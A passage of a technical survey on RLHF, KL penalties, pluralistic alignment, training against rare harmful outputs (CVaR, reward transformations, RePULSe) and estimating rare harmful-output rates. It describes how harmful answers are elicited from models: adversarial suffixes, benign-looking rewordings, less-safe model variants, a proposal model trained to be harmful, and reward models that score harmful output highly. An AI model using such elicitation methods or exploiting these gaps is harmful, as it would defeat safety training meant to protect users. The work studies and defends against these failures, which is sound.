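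Korbak and the critics could therefore both want varied story ideas and still disagree about how to get them. Rewarding sets of ideas requires a measure of how similar two ideas are, and a policy can exploit flaws in that measure. A target based on the reference model needs no such measure, but it includes whatever the reference model overproduces. An experiment could train the same model each way and ask people to judge the quality and variety of ten separate replies from each version.

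### Protection against bad feedback

Besides preserving variety, staying close to the reference model may protect against unreliable feedback. Another commenter argued that people may never learn to give reliable feedback on complex goals, such as telling the truth. If so, a policy that matches a conditional of the original model (its distribution restricted to texts with some property) is safer than one that optimises for the feedback without constraint. Korbak similarly argued that if web text is already close to what people want, the reward model only has to be accurate on that kind of text, and that a Bayesian should not trust the reward model blindly anyway.

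On a factual question, this protection again depends on β. A reference model might give the true answer 90% of the time and a popular misconception 10% of the time, while the reward model scores the misconception one point higher. The target distribution then gives the true answer 77% of the time at β = 1 but almost never at β = 0.1. If the reference model favoured the misconception instead, staying close to it would preserve the error.

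The argument also applies better to a true conditional distribution than to the exponential target. Filtering limits how much more likely any answer can become, but the exponential target does not. The KL penalty can also fail altogether under the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. Even an exact conditional distribution can be ambiguous, because the texts a rater would find helpful include some whose author only pretends to help.

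A developer might want an agent to stay close to the behaviour of a trusted person, but the reference model only predicts that behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* proves that when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, the KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

An agent's KL divergence from a trusted person can be much larger than its divergence from a prediction of that person. If the person would never take some action, an agent that always takes it has an infinite divergence from the person. But a predictor that is unsure what the person would do might give the action a probability of one in a thousand. The agent's divergence from the predictor is then only log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

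Experiments are needed to show how well the penalty protects real models. In 2022 the commenters generally expected many methods to work because training changed the policy only a little. Informative tests therefore need much stronger optimisation and an independent measure of quality.

### Agents that act over many steps

Kirk's main objection concerned models that query a search engine, call other software or hold a conversation. The results of these actions depend partly on the environment, so the model has to do more than produce the right distribution of text. Kirk expected future systems to work this way and thought they would need a policy.

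Korbak agreed that interaction makes the distinction clearer. An agent has a separate distribution over actions for each situation, and reinforcement learning tends to collapse each distribution onto one best action, which is arguably what one wants from an agent. Korbak attributed the remaining difference to a philosophical question about whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a store of knowledge and common sense, in which case closeness to human text may be valuable in itself.

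There is also a mathematical difference. In another comment, Korbak notes that exponentiating total reward over many steps makes an agent too optimistic, because it effectively assumes that the environment will turn out as well as possible. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.1 on average. If the reference model chooses each option half the time and β = 1, conditioning on exp(r) gives them these weights:

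certain reward: e¹ = 2.7

gamble: 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁰ = 221

Suppose an agent starts with no preference between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with a 1% chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise nothing. The Bayesian posterior, conditioned on success, weights each option by the average of its exponentiated reward, which favours the gamble by 81 to 1. Maximising expected reward with a KL penalty on the agent's choices (with coefficient 1) instead exponentiates each option's average reward. The weights are then e¹ and e^0.1, so the agent is 2.5 times as likely to choose the certain reward as the gamble. The two calculations agree for a single text with a fixed score, but differ when an action has random consequences, because conditioning on success treats a lucky outcome as evidence that the agent chose the gamble.

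An agent that is still learning must sometimes explore to find out what its actions do. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that a popular approximation based on inference can do badly even on very basic problems because of this need to explore. A small modification restores good performance. The paper connects the modified algorithm with Thompson sampling, in which an agent chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Randomness can thus help an agent while it is learning, even if the best final policy is deterministic.

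### Questions on which people disagree

Contested moral and political questions may have no best answer. Even in ordinary RLHF, annotators agreed with one another only 68% of the time in one early study and 72% in another, according to figures that Korbak and colleagues collected. They argue that such disagreement makes the idea of a correct reward problematic.

One proposal, distributional pluralism, is that a model's answers should match the spread of views in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if 70% of people hold an opinion, the model should express it 70% of the time. The survey also describes two alternatives. An "Overton" model presents all the reasonable views in its answer, and a steerable model adopts a particular perspective when the context calls for it.

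RLHF can produce the 70/30 split under special conditions: everyone prefers the answer that matches their own view, the reference model gives each view half the time, and β = 1. The Bradley–Terry scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the target gives the majority view 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the minority view's probability falls to about 0.02%. If the reference model already matches the population, even β = 1 raises the majority view to 84%, because its popularity is included in both the reference model and the reward.

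*PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites studies in which RLHF concentrated models' survey answers on a few options, and *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that base models reflect values across countries better than models that have been trained further. These findings somewhat support Korbak's suggestion that the original distribution contains something worth keeping. They do not show that it closely matches any population, since people who write web text are not a representative sample.

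Developers could use survey data to set the target distribution directly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few papers have tried to train models to match a distribution of human values, and does so using values measured for every question. It criticises an earlier method for assuming that models of different communities represent those communities well. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates a population's opinions without training, by generating a distribution of answers from each of several perspectives and combining them.

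*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a recent theoretical paper, suggests that diverse user preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down, which weakens one motive for abandoning it. The paper compares an RLHF-trained model's average usefulness across users with the best achievable average. If the outputs used as training data have the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF, the trained model can be nearly optimal. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

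Maximising average usefulness can conflict with matching the spread of users' views. Suppose 70% of users hold view A and 30% hold view B, and an answer is worth 1 to users who share its view and 0 to the rest. Always giving A has an average value of 0.70. Giving A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time averages only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, because more users receive the view they reject. An answer that explained both views, and was worth 0.8 to everyone, would beat either policy without any randomness. Researchers can measure whether people value such an answer that highly, but it is a question of values whether a minority view deserves a share of the answers even when that lowers average usefulness.

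*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can match a population's overall split while systematically misrepresenting particular groups within it. For example, if 90% of one group and 50% of another group of equal size hold a view, 70% hold it overall. A model that expressed the view 70% of the time when asked to speak for either group would match the total but be off by 20 percentage points for each group.

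Surveys can measure what share of a population holds each view, but they cannot determine whether that population should be a country, the world or a product's users, or which questions should count as contested. If 30% of a population holds a false belief about a vaccine, a model that matched the population would give 30% of users false medical information.

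## Why rare bad outputs survive training on the average, and how to train against them

Some answers should never appear, and people can agree on this even if they disagree about how varied a model's answers should be. Training on average reward makes most of these answers much less common. The last few are harder to remove because the policy learns from its own samples, which seldom include a bad answer once bad answers are rare.

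### Learning only from what the policy samples

REINFORCE and its relatives, including PPO and GRPO, estimate the direction of each update from sampled outputs:

E_{y∼π} [ (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Here b is the baseline. An output that is not in the batch adds nothing to the estimate, however bad it is. Zhao and colleagues point out that training therefore directly lowers a bad output's probability only when the policy samples it.

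Suppose one kind of harmful output has a probability of one in a million on every prompt. A training run of 10,000 steps with 512 samples per step draws 5.12 million outputs, so this kind appears about five times. A one-in-a-billion output has about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all. A failure that occurs on only one prompt is much less likely to be sampled. With 20,000 training prompts, each prompt gets 256 samples, so a one-in-a-million answer to a single prompt has about a one-in-4,000 chance of appearing.

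The signal also fades as training succeeds. In the simplified policy with one logit per output, the direct push on an output equals its probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the average. Near the end of training, when the other outputs have almost settled, the probability p of an output that scores Δ below average follows

d/dt log p = −Δ · p, so p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ + Δ · t),

where p₀ is the probability at the start of this period. Halving the probability takes a time of 1/(Δ · p₀). Going from one in a million to one in two million therefore takes 10,000 times as long as going from 1% to 0.5%, and each further halving takes twice as long as the one before.

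The optimum of the penalised objective would suppress such an output far more strongly. At β = 0.1, it would make an output five points worse than the others e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times rarer relative to them. But a rare output barely affects the average, so a policy can suppress it far less than the optimum would and still score almost as well.

### Two indirect routes

An output that the policy never samples can still become less likely. One reason is that probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes good answers more likely, the others must lose probability.

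Suppose a good answer and an ordinary bad answer each have a probability of about 50%, and a harmful output that never appears in training has a probability of one in a million. Plain gradient ascent raises the good answer's logit and lowers the ordinary bad answer's by the same amount, and leaves the harmful output's logit unchanged. By the time the ordinary bad answer's probability has fallen to 0.1%, that answer is 500 times rarer than at the start, but the harmful output is only 16 times rarer. Another tenfold fall in the ordinary bad answer's probability makes the harmful output only about three times rarer. The harmful output therefore makes up a growing share of the remaining failures. As in the four-answer example, normalisation can also make a harmful output more likely for a while.

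Training can also reduce rare bad outputs through generalisation. A neural network uses the same weights for every output, so an update against one set of instructions for a weapon probably makes similar instructions less likely too. Zhao and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they subtracted a fixed penalty from all rewards below a threshold. Penalising merely poor outputs as well as those they defined as bad reduced bad outputs more than penalising only the bad ones, presumably because poor outputs are easier to sample and training against them also makes bad outputs less likely.

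It is hard to predict how far an update will generalise. It may barely reduce the probability of a harmful answer in an unusual style or language. DPO has a related weakness, since it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and relies on generalisation to suppress any bad output missing from that set.

In the two-token experiment with DistilGPT2, REINFORCE and PPO quickly reduced the total probability of outputs containing the listed words, mostly swear words, but made little further progress as the training signal faded.

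### Training on the worst answers

One remedy changes the quantity that training raises. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at risk level α is the average reward over the worst α fraction of outputs:

CVaR_α = E[ r | r ≤ q_α ]

Here q_α is the α-quantile, the highest reward in that worst fraction. At α = 1, CVaR is the expected reward. In the four-answer example, the reference model's CVaR is 0.50 at α = 1, −0.003 at α = 0.1, −0.3 at α = 0.001 and −3 at α = 0.0001. The harmful answer D has a probability of one in 10,000, so it has little effect on CVaR until α is close to that probability.

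With N sampled answers, the gradient is approximately

(1/(αN)) · Σ_{i: rᵢ ≤ q_α} (rᵢ − q_α) · ∇ log π(yᵢ)

Only answers in the worst fraction contribute, and the factor 1/α enlarges their effect. At α = 0.001, the average push on D is −0.3, compared with −0.00035 under expected reward. But the policy still samples D only once in 10,000 answers. D contributes a push of −3,000 when it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so the update is extremely noisy.

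CVaR training also discards most of its data. At α = 0.01, only about five answers in a batch of 512 affect the update. At α = 0.000001, a batch would need about a million answers to contain one from the tail, because CVaR gives rare failures more weight without sampling them more often.

Another difficulty is that the gradient only makes bad answers less likely, without directly crediting the good answers that should replace them. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by introducing risk aversion gradually. The method starts from a model fine-tuned on positive examples and trains on whole batches at first. It then drops progressively more of the highest-scoring answers from each batch until only the worst α fraction remains. PPO updates the policy on the remaining answers, with the usual KL penalty.

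They tested the method on two older models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. In one task, the model had to complete a film review with a positive ending, even if the opening was scathing. In two others, it had to continue text without toxicity. The table shows average scores on the worst prompts, where higher is better:

| Task and model | Before training | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
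|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

Risk-averse training did better in every row. Its advantage in the first row is less certain than it looks, because the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. The GPT-J figures come from a single run on 70% of the training data.

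The "tail" in these experiments consists of difficult prompts rather than rare answers to an ordinary prompt. Training generated one completion per sampled prompt, so the lowest-scoring completions in a batch came largely from the most hostile prompts. The reported risk levels were between 0.2 and 0.4. The results therefore support using CVaR to improve answers to roughly the hardest fifth of prompts, but provide little evidence about one-in-a-million outputs.

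### One model for many risk levels

A policy trained at one value of α has a fixed degree of caution. A medical service and a story-writing tool may need different degrees, and training a separate model for each is expensive. Liu and colleagues trained a single policy that takes α as an additional input, so the operator can choose the risk level when the model is in use.

Their method relies on another way of writing CVaR:

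CVaR_α = max_η { η − (1/α) · E[ max(η − r, 0) ] }

The best threshold η is the α-quantile. A small network predicts it for each prompt and risk level, and training moves it up when fewer than a fraction α of the answers fall below it and down when more do. The policy then receives a modified score, which is η for every answer above the threshold, so excellent and acceptable answers count the same. An answer below the threshold loses 1/α points from η for each point it falls short (ten points at α = 0.1).

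To make the policy depend on the risk level α, Liu and colleagues added five small sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, and a network that mixes them according to α. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, this increased the number of parameters by about 1% and training time by 8%. Writing the risk level into the prompt worked less well.

They trained at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested at levels in between by sampling 64 answers per prompt and averaging the worst ones. Higher scores are better in this table:

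| Policy | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
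| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The single model nearly matches the separately trained ones. The first three rows use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

The risk level matters a great deal in practice, although in theory it should not matter at all. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the penalised reward, r − β · log(π/π_ref). Under the exact target distribution of ordinary RLHF, this quantity equals β log Z for every answer, so the worst answers score the same as the average. No policy can do better, since CVaR never exceeds the average and the average penalised reward never exceeds β log Z. A perfect optimiser would therefore reach the same distribution at every risk level. The risk level changes behaviour in practice because training stops short of that distribution or the network cannot represent it.

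The tails in this study are also very wide. With 64 answers per prompt, the smallest observable tail is a single answer, or 1.6%. The theory suggests much smaller risk levels would be difficult. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the gradient's squared error grows in proportion to 1/α², so lowering α from 0.1 to one in a million makes the bound ten billion times larger. They offer no general rule for choosing α, and recommend that operators in high-stakes fields restrict users to a range that has passed testing.

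### Changing the reward

The modified score in the previous method is one example of a reward transformation, which makes low rewards count for more while the algorithm still maximises an average. Zhao and colleagues tested a smoother version:

r′(y) = r(y) − c · e^{−k·r(y)}

The constants c and k control the size and steepness of the extra penalty. With both set to 1, the four answers' scores of 0, 1, 2 and −3 become −1, 0.63, 1.86 and −23.1. The gap between the best answer and the harmful one grows from 5 points to 25, and the average push on D at the start of training becomes about 6.5 times as strong.

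This helps with failures that the policy still samples occasionally. A failure with a probability of one in a million would need a far larger penalty to offset its rarity, and the occasional sample would then cause a very large update. The transformation also changes the ranking of policies, because it ranks a reliably mediocre policy above one that is usually excellent and sometimes poor.

Dorka applies a similar idea to uncertainty about a single answer. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so an answer that half of raters love and half hate can score the same as one that everybody finds average. Dorka's model instead predicts 19 quantiles of the score, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

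The model learns each quantile with an asymmetric loss. For the 5th percentile, a prediction one point too high adds 0.95 to the loss, and one that is a point too low adds 0.05. The total loss is lowest when about 5% of the actual ratings fall below the prediction. The model learns separate quantiles for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety, and a small network combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

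On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of answers, this model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts single numbers. It scored slightly lower than that model on the safety questions, 91.1 against 92.2.

For training, Dorka replaces the average of the predicted scores with

U = E[ −e^{−λr} ],

where the average runs over the predicted scores for one answer, and a larger λ gives more weight to low ones. Suppose λ is 5, and all raters score one answer at 0.5, while half score another at 0.1 and half at 0.9. Both average 0.5, but the disputed answer has the same utility as one that everybody scores at about 0.235.

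Dorka trained two policies based on Llama-3 8B, one with the average score as the reward and one with this utility. The second had a similar expected reward but higher predicted scores at the 5th to 25th percentiles. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and these measurements. The percentiles are taken from the distribution of scores predicted for each answer, so they don't measure the worst 5% of the policy's answers.

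The method captures disagreement in the ratings, but not the reward model's uncertainty about unfamiliar outputs. The model can give an unfamiliar harmful output a high score and predict little disagreement, in which case the utility won't discourage it. Scoring a rare output more accurately also doesn't help if the policy never samples that output in training.

### A second model that looks for bad outputs

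Zhao and colleagues address the sampling problem with RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), which trains a second language model to produce low-reward outputs and then trains the main model to make those outputs less likely. RePULSe searches for bad answers to a given prompt, whereas automated red-teaming usually searches for prompts that lead a model to misbehave.

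The method first defines a distribution σ that favours bad outputs:

σ(y) ∝ π(y) · e^{−k·r(y)}

This is the target of RLHF with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy in place of the reference model. It favours bad outputs that the policy might still produce. If the policy is the reference model from the four-answer example, D makes up 0.3% of σ at k = 1 but 99.8% at k = 5. σ changes as the policy improves, so the search moves on to the remaining failures. Versions of σ based on the original model worked less well in limited tests.

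The main model's loss is

L = −E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] + a · E_{y∼σ}[ log π(y) ]

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, optionally with a KL penalty. The second lowers the log-probability of outputs drawn from σ, which is held fixed when computing the gradient. The constant a sets the balance between the two terms, and a = 0 gives standard training.

Nobody can sample from σ exactly, so the second model, called the proposal and written q, learns to approximate it. Each training step works as follows:

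```
sample answers from the proposal q and score them
weight each answer by π(y) · exp(−k · r(y)) / q(y)
rescale the weights to add up to 1 for each prompt
update q so that it comes closer to σ
sample answers from the policy π and score them
update π to raise the expected reward of its own answers
    and to lower log π(y) for q's answers, in proportion to their weights
```

As in DPG, the weights correct for the difference between q and σ. If the policy itself were used as the proposal, the expected update would be the same as under a reward transformation, up to a factor that depends on the prompt. The advantage of RePULSe therefore comes from sampling from a separate proposal, not from penalising low rewards more heavily.

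#### Why the proposal needs coverage

The proposal q is trained to reduce the forward divergence KL(σ ‖ q) because it must cover many kinds of failure. If σ assigns half its probability to insults and half to dangerous medical advice, a proposal that produced only insults would give the main model no direct training against the medical advice.

Zhao and colleagues also tried training the proposal with DPG. DPG did worse on the larger tasks and sometimes fell into a feedback loop. When all the proposal's samples for a prompt were identical, DPG made that text even more likely, which narrowed the proposal further. Contrastive twist learning, the loss they chose, has a second term that cancels the update in this case.

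Applying ordinary REINFORCE to the proposal's samples, with their average reward as the baseline, also failed, though it seems a natural choice. Nearly all the samples were bad, so the least bad ones scored above the baseline and the policy learned to produce them. RePULSe avoids this by lowering the probability of every output it draws from σ.

#### The experiments

In the two-token experiment, RePULSe reduced the probability of the listed words throughout training. By the end, the policy produced neutral but odd phrases such as "member member", and the proposal typically replaced the second word with a vulgar one.

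The main experiments used two small models on 20,000 prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and requests designed to elicit harm:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Definition of a bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
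| KL penalty strength β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test samples per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe needs samples from both models at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. The standard methods went through the prompts four times and RePULSe twice, so its policy received half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average penalised reward and the frequency of bad outputs, although in the first setting the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were least common. The advantage was larger when all methods received the same number of policy updates.

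They also attacked the trained models by searching for a ten-token string that would make a chosen harmful reply likely when added to a prompt. An attack counted as a success if any of 1,000 subsequent answers fell below the threshold for a bad output. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts.

The failures in these experiments were uncommon, but not extremely rare. As a second measure, the researchers averaged over the worst 0.01% of outputs in the first setting and the worst 0.3% in the second. They chose these percentages to match the rewards of their bad outputs, which suggests that bad outputs made up roughly one in 10,000 samples in the first setting and three in 1,000 in the second. Standard training in the first setting drew about 400,000 samples, so a one-in-a-million output would have appeared 0.4 times on average, and the researchers could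 not have measured a change in its frequency from the test samples. It is therefore unknown whether RePULSe works at such low probabilities.

The proposal typically starts as a copy of the policy, so it also has to sample bad outputs before it can learn to produce them. The exponential in σ helps by giving worse answers more weight, which lets the proposal move gradually toward worse outputs. This gradual movement doesn't lead to a harmful output that resembles no other low-reward output. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be greater for models that start out well trained, since their samples contain fewer failures to learn from.

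They also warn that the proposal model is trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

### The cost in average reward

Training can reduce bad outputs without lowering average reward. In the two-token experiment, it did so with no KL penalty and with penalties of strength β = 0.1 and 1. At β = 10 there was a trade-off, which RePULSe handled better than a reward transformation did.

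Zhao and colleagues explain that a KL penalty makes some trade-off unavoidable once training has converged. The exact optimum gives bad outputs a small but positive probability, so any policy that gives them less has a lower penalised reward. The loss is small and follows from the formula for the penalised objective. If the optimum gives bad outputs a total probability of ε, removing them and rescaling the rest gives a KL divergence from the optimum of log(1/(1 − ε)), or about ε, and lowers the objective by about β · ε. At β = 0.2 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is 0.00002.

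Any visible loss must therefore come mainly from side effects. An update against a bad output also changes good outputs that share words or ideas with it, and training on failures leaves less time for improving ordinary answers. In the main experiments, setting the value of a too high noticeably lowered average performance. With weaker KL penalties, where the standard methods were still improving, two passes of RePULSe fell far behind four passes of standard training.

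The CVaR results are mixed. The table of risk levels includes the average over the worst 80% of answers, which is close to an ordinary average. On the safety and toxicity tasks, the policy trained at α = 0.1 beat the one trained at α = 0.9 even on this measure, so caution did not appear to reduce average performance. On film reviews, the α = 0.1 policy scored 0.79 and the α = 0.9 policy scored 0.89, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of about 0.25 between training runs.

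Chaudhary and colleagues found a loss of fluency instead. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to a fixed set of well-written reviews, also rose from 46.3 to 48.6.

Caution may have improved averages in these tests because failures were common. Fixing poor answers raises the average when they make up a fifth of the total, but fixing a one-in-a-million failure adds almost nothing, so even a slight drop in the quality of ordinary answers would lower the average overall.

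### When the reward model approves of the bad output

All three remedies depend on the reward model giving the bad output a low score. If the reward model mistakenly scores D at 8, D is not in the worst fraction for CVaR, and the reward transformation leaves D's score very close to 8. At k = 5, D's share of σ is below 10⁻²⁰, so the proposal in RePULSe would learn to avoid D, while the ordinary reward term would keep making D more common.

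CVaR training offers some protection early on. With a learned threshold, D would earn no more than any other answer above the threshold, which should slow the increase in its probability, but nothing in the method would reduce that probability.

The usual tests would also miss this failure. For evaluation, Liu and colleagues, Dorka, and the main RePULSe experiments relied mainly on the models that supplied the training reward, so a harmful answer with a high score would count as a success. The word list in the two-token experiment was an independent check. Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model to judge safety, and its judgments broadly agreed with their main results, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the reward model.

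A reward model can also score harmless answers too low. If it gives very low scores to frank medical advice or to an unfamiliar dialect, these methods will suppress those answers more thoroughly than training on the average would.

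## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to observe

The simplest way to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. If each answer to a prompt has probability p of being harmful, the probability that n samples include no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^{−np} when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so seeing no harmful answers in n samples rules out, with 95% confidence, any p above about 3/n.

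A thousand harmless answers are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. Ten thousand are compatible with 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million queries a day. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes 3 million harmless answers, and the result covers only the prompt that was sampled. Measuring a rate takes even more samples than bounding it. With n samples and a true failure rate of p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 million samples if one answer in a million fails.

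Small samples can also give the wrong ranking of models. In Angell and colleagues' test of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more of them beyond about 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given harmful answers to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Even 10,000 samples give only a rough estimate of a low rate. If ten of the answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.048% to 0.18%.

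### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second distribution, the proposal q, which gives harmful answers much more often. Let h(y) be 1 if a judge marks answer y as harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer is

p = Σ_y π(y) · h(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) turns this sum into an average over the proposal's samples:

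p = Σ_y q(y) · (π(y)/q(y)) · h(y) = E_{y∼q}[ w(y) · h(y) ], where w(y) = π(y)/q(y)

With k answers drawn from q, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased (correct on average over repeated runs) as long as q can produce every harmful answer the policy can. DPG and RePULSe use the same kind of weights in training.

In the four-answer example, the reference model gives answer D 0.01% of the time. If a proposal gives D half the time, each D has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of 100 samples would be D, so the estimate would be about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, with a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs a million samples for the same precision.

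The example is easy because it has only one harmful answer and so only one weight. When there are many harmful answers, the estimate's precision depends on how much their weights vary. The ideal proposal is the policy restricted to harmful answers, π(y) · h(y)/p. Every weight then equals p, so a single sample would give the exact probability. But sampling from that distribution would require a way to find the rare answers.

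An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in almost every run. Suppose a policy gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 1 in 100,000 and another kind with probability 9 in 100,000. The proposal gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in a million samples. Out of 1,000 runs with 1,000 samples each, about 999 contain no answer of the second kind and return roughly 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. The remaining run contains one such answer, with a weight of 90, and returns about 0.09. The average over all the runs is right, but a typical run greatly underestimates the risk, and its samples don't reveal the error.

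### Harmful answers to a given request

Angell and colleagues used modified versions of the tested model, which refuse less often, as proposals. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models compound in long answers. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weights of 200-token answers typically vary by a factor of about 17 in either direction.

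They therefore kept the proposal close to the original model in two ways. They blended the two models' next-token probabilities, which limits how large any token's ratio can be, and they switched to the original model partway through an answer, which makes every later ratio equal to 1. They chose the settings that minimised an estimate of the forward KL divergence, KL(ideal proposal ‖ actual proposal), which penalises a proposal that misses some kinds of harmful answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal, then used that proposal for all of them.

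Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain samples. The researchers report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling across the experiments, and that 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

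These checks cover only probabilities that plain sampling can measure, because the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. Importance sampling also gave much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Finding no harmful answer in 10,000 samples shows only that the probability is below about 0.0003. The true probability could be far above 5 × 10⁻¹² if the proposal misses some kinds of harmful answer.

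The estimate can also be low for one wording of a request and high for another. The researchers had another language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the tested model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, since some estimates will be too high by chance, but fresh plain samples confirmed the effect. On 100 requests with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

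### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A less safe version of a model can also provide an estimate without any weights. In a 2026 report, Pernice and Aranguri mixed the next-token logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version that rarely refuses, using a setting α that runs from 0 (the less safe version) to 1 (the original model). They measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at values of α where compliance was common enough to count. Once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

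For example, if the rate is 30% at α = 0.5, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.7, extrapolating the line gives 3 in a million at α = 1. The prediction is sensitive to the slope. If the true rate falls by a factor of 8 instead of 10 for each 0.1 increase in α after 0.7, the prediction is too low by a factor of about 2.

Pernice and Aranguri's method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples on a test of separating two groups of harmful requests. Qwen refused every request in both groups in all of 100 attempts, but over 100,000 attempts it complied at least once with each request in the first group and never with those in the second. They calculated how often a method gave a higher score to a request from the first group than to one from the second, so their headline result doesn't show how accurately the method estimates a rate.

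It also beat importance sampling, but the researchers used the less safe version itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The extrapolation is not guaranteed to be unbiased either. It relies on a straight-line pattern that the researchers observed in one small model and acknowledge may not hold elsewhere.

### From a test set to deployment

Both of these methods fix the prompt and estimate the randomness in the model's answers. In deployment the prompts vary too. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

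1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 prompts does is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and used it to predict this chance for the remaining 70%. The predictions were close, but the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the test gives little evidence that predictions would be as close for requests on new subjects.

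Counting prompts in this way gives no information about values of τ above the highest in the test set. Jones and colleagues extend the curve with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. For a broad class of distributions, the theory predicts that the share of prompts with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when ψ is high:

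log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

The highest score among n prompts should be near the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Replacing the left-hand side with log(1/n) gives the forecast

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Under this fit, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by another third for each further tenfold increase gives forecasts of 0.2% for 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

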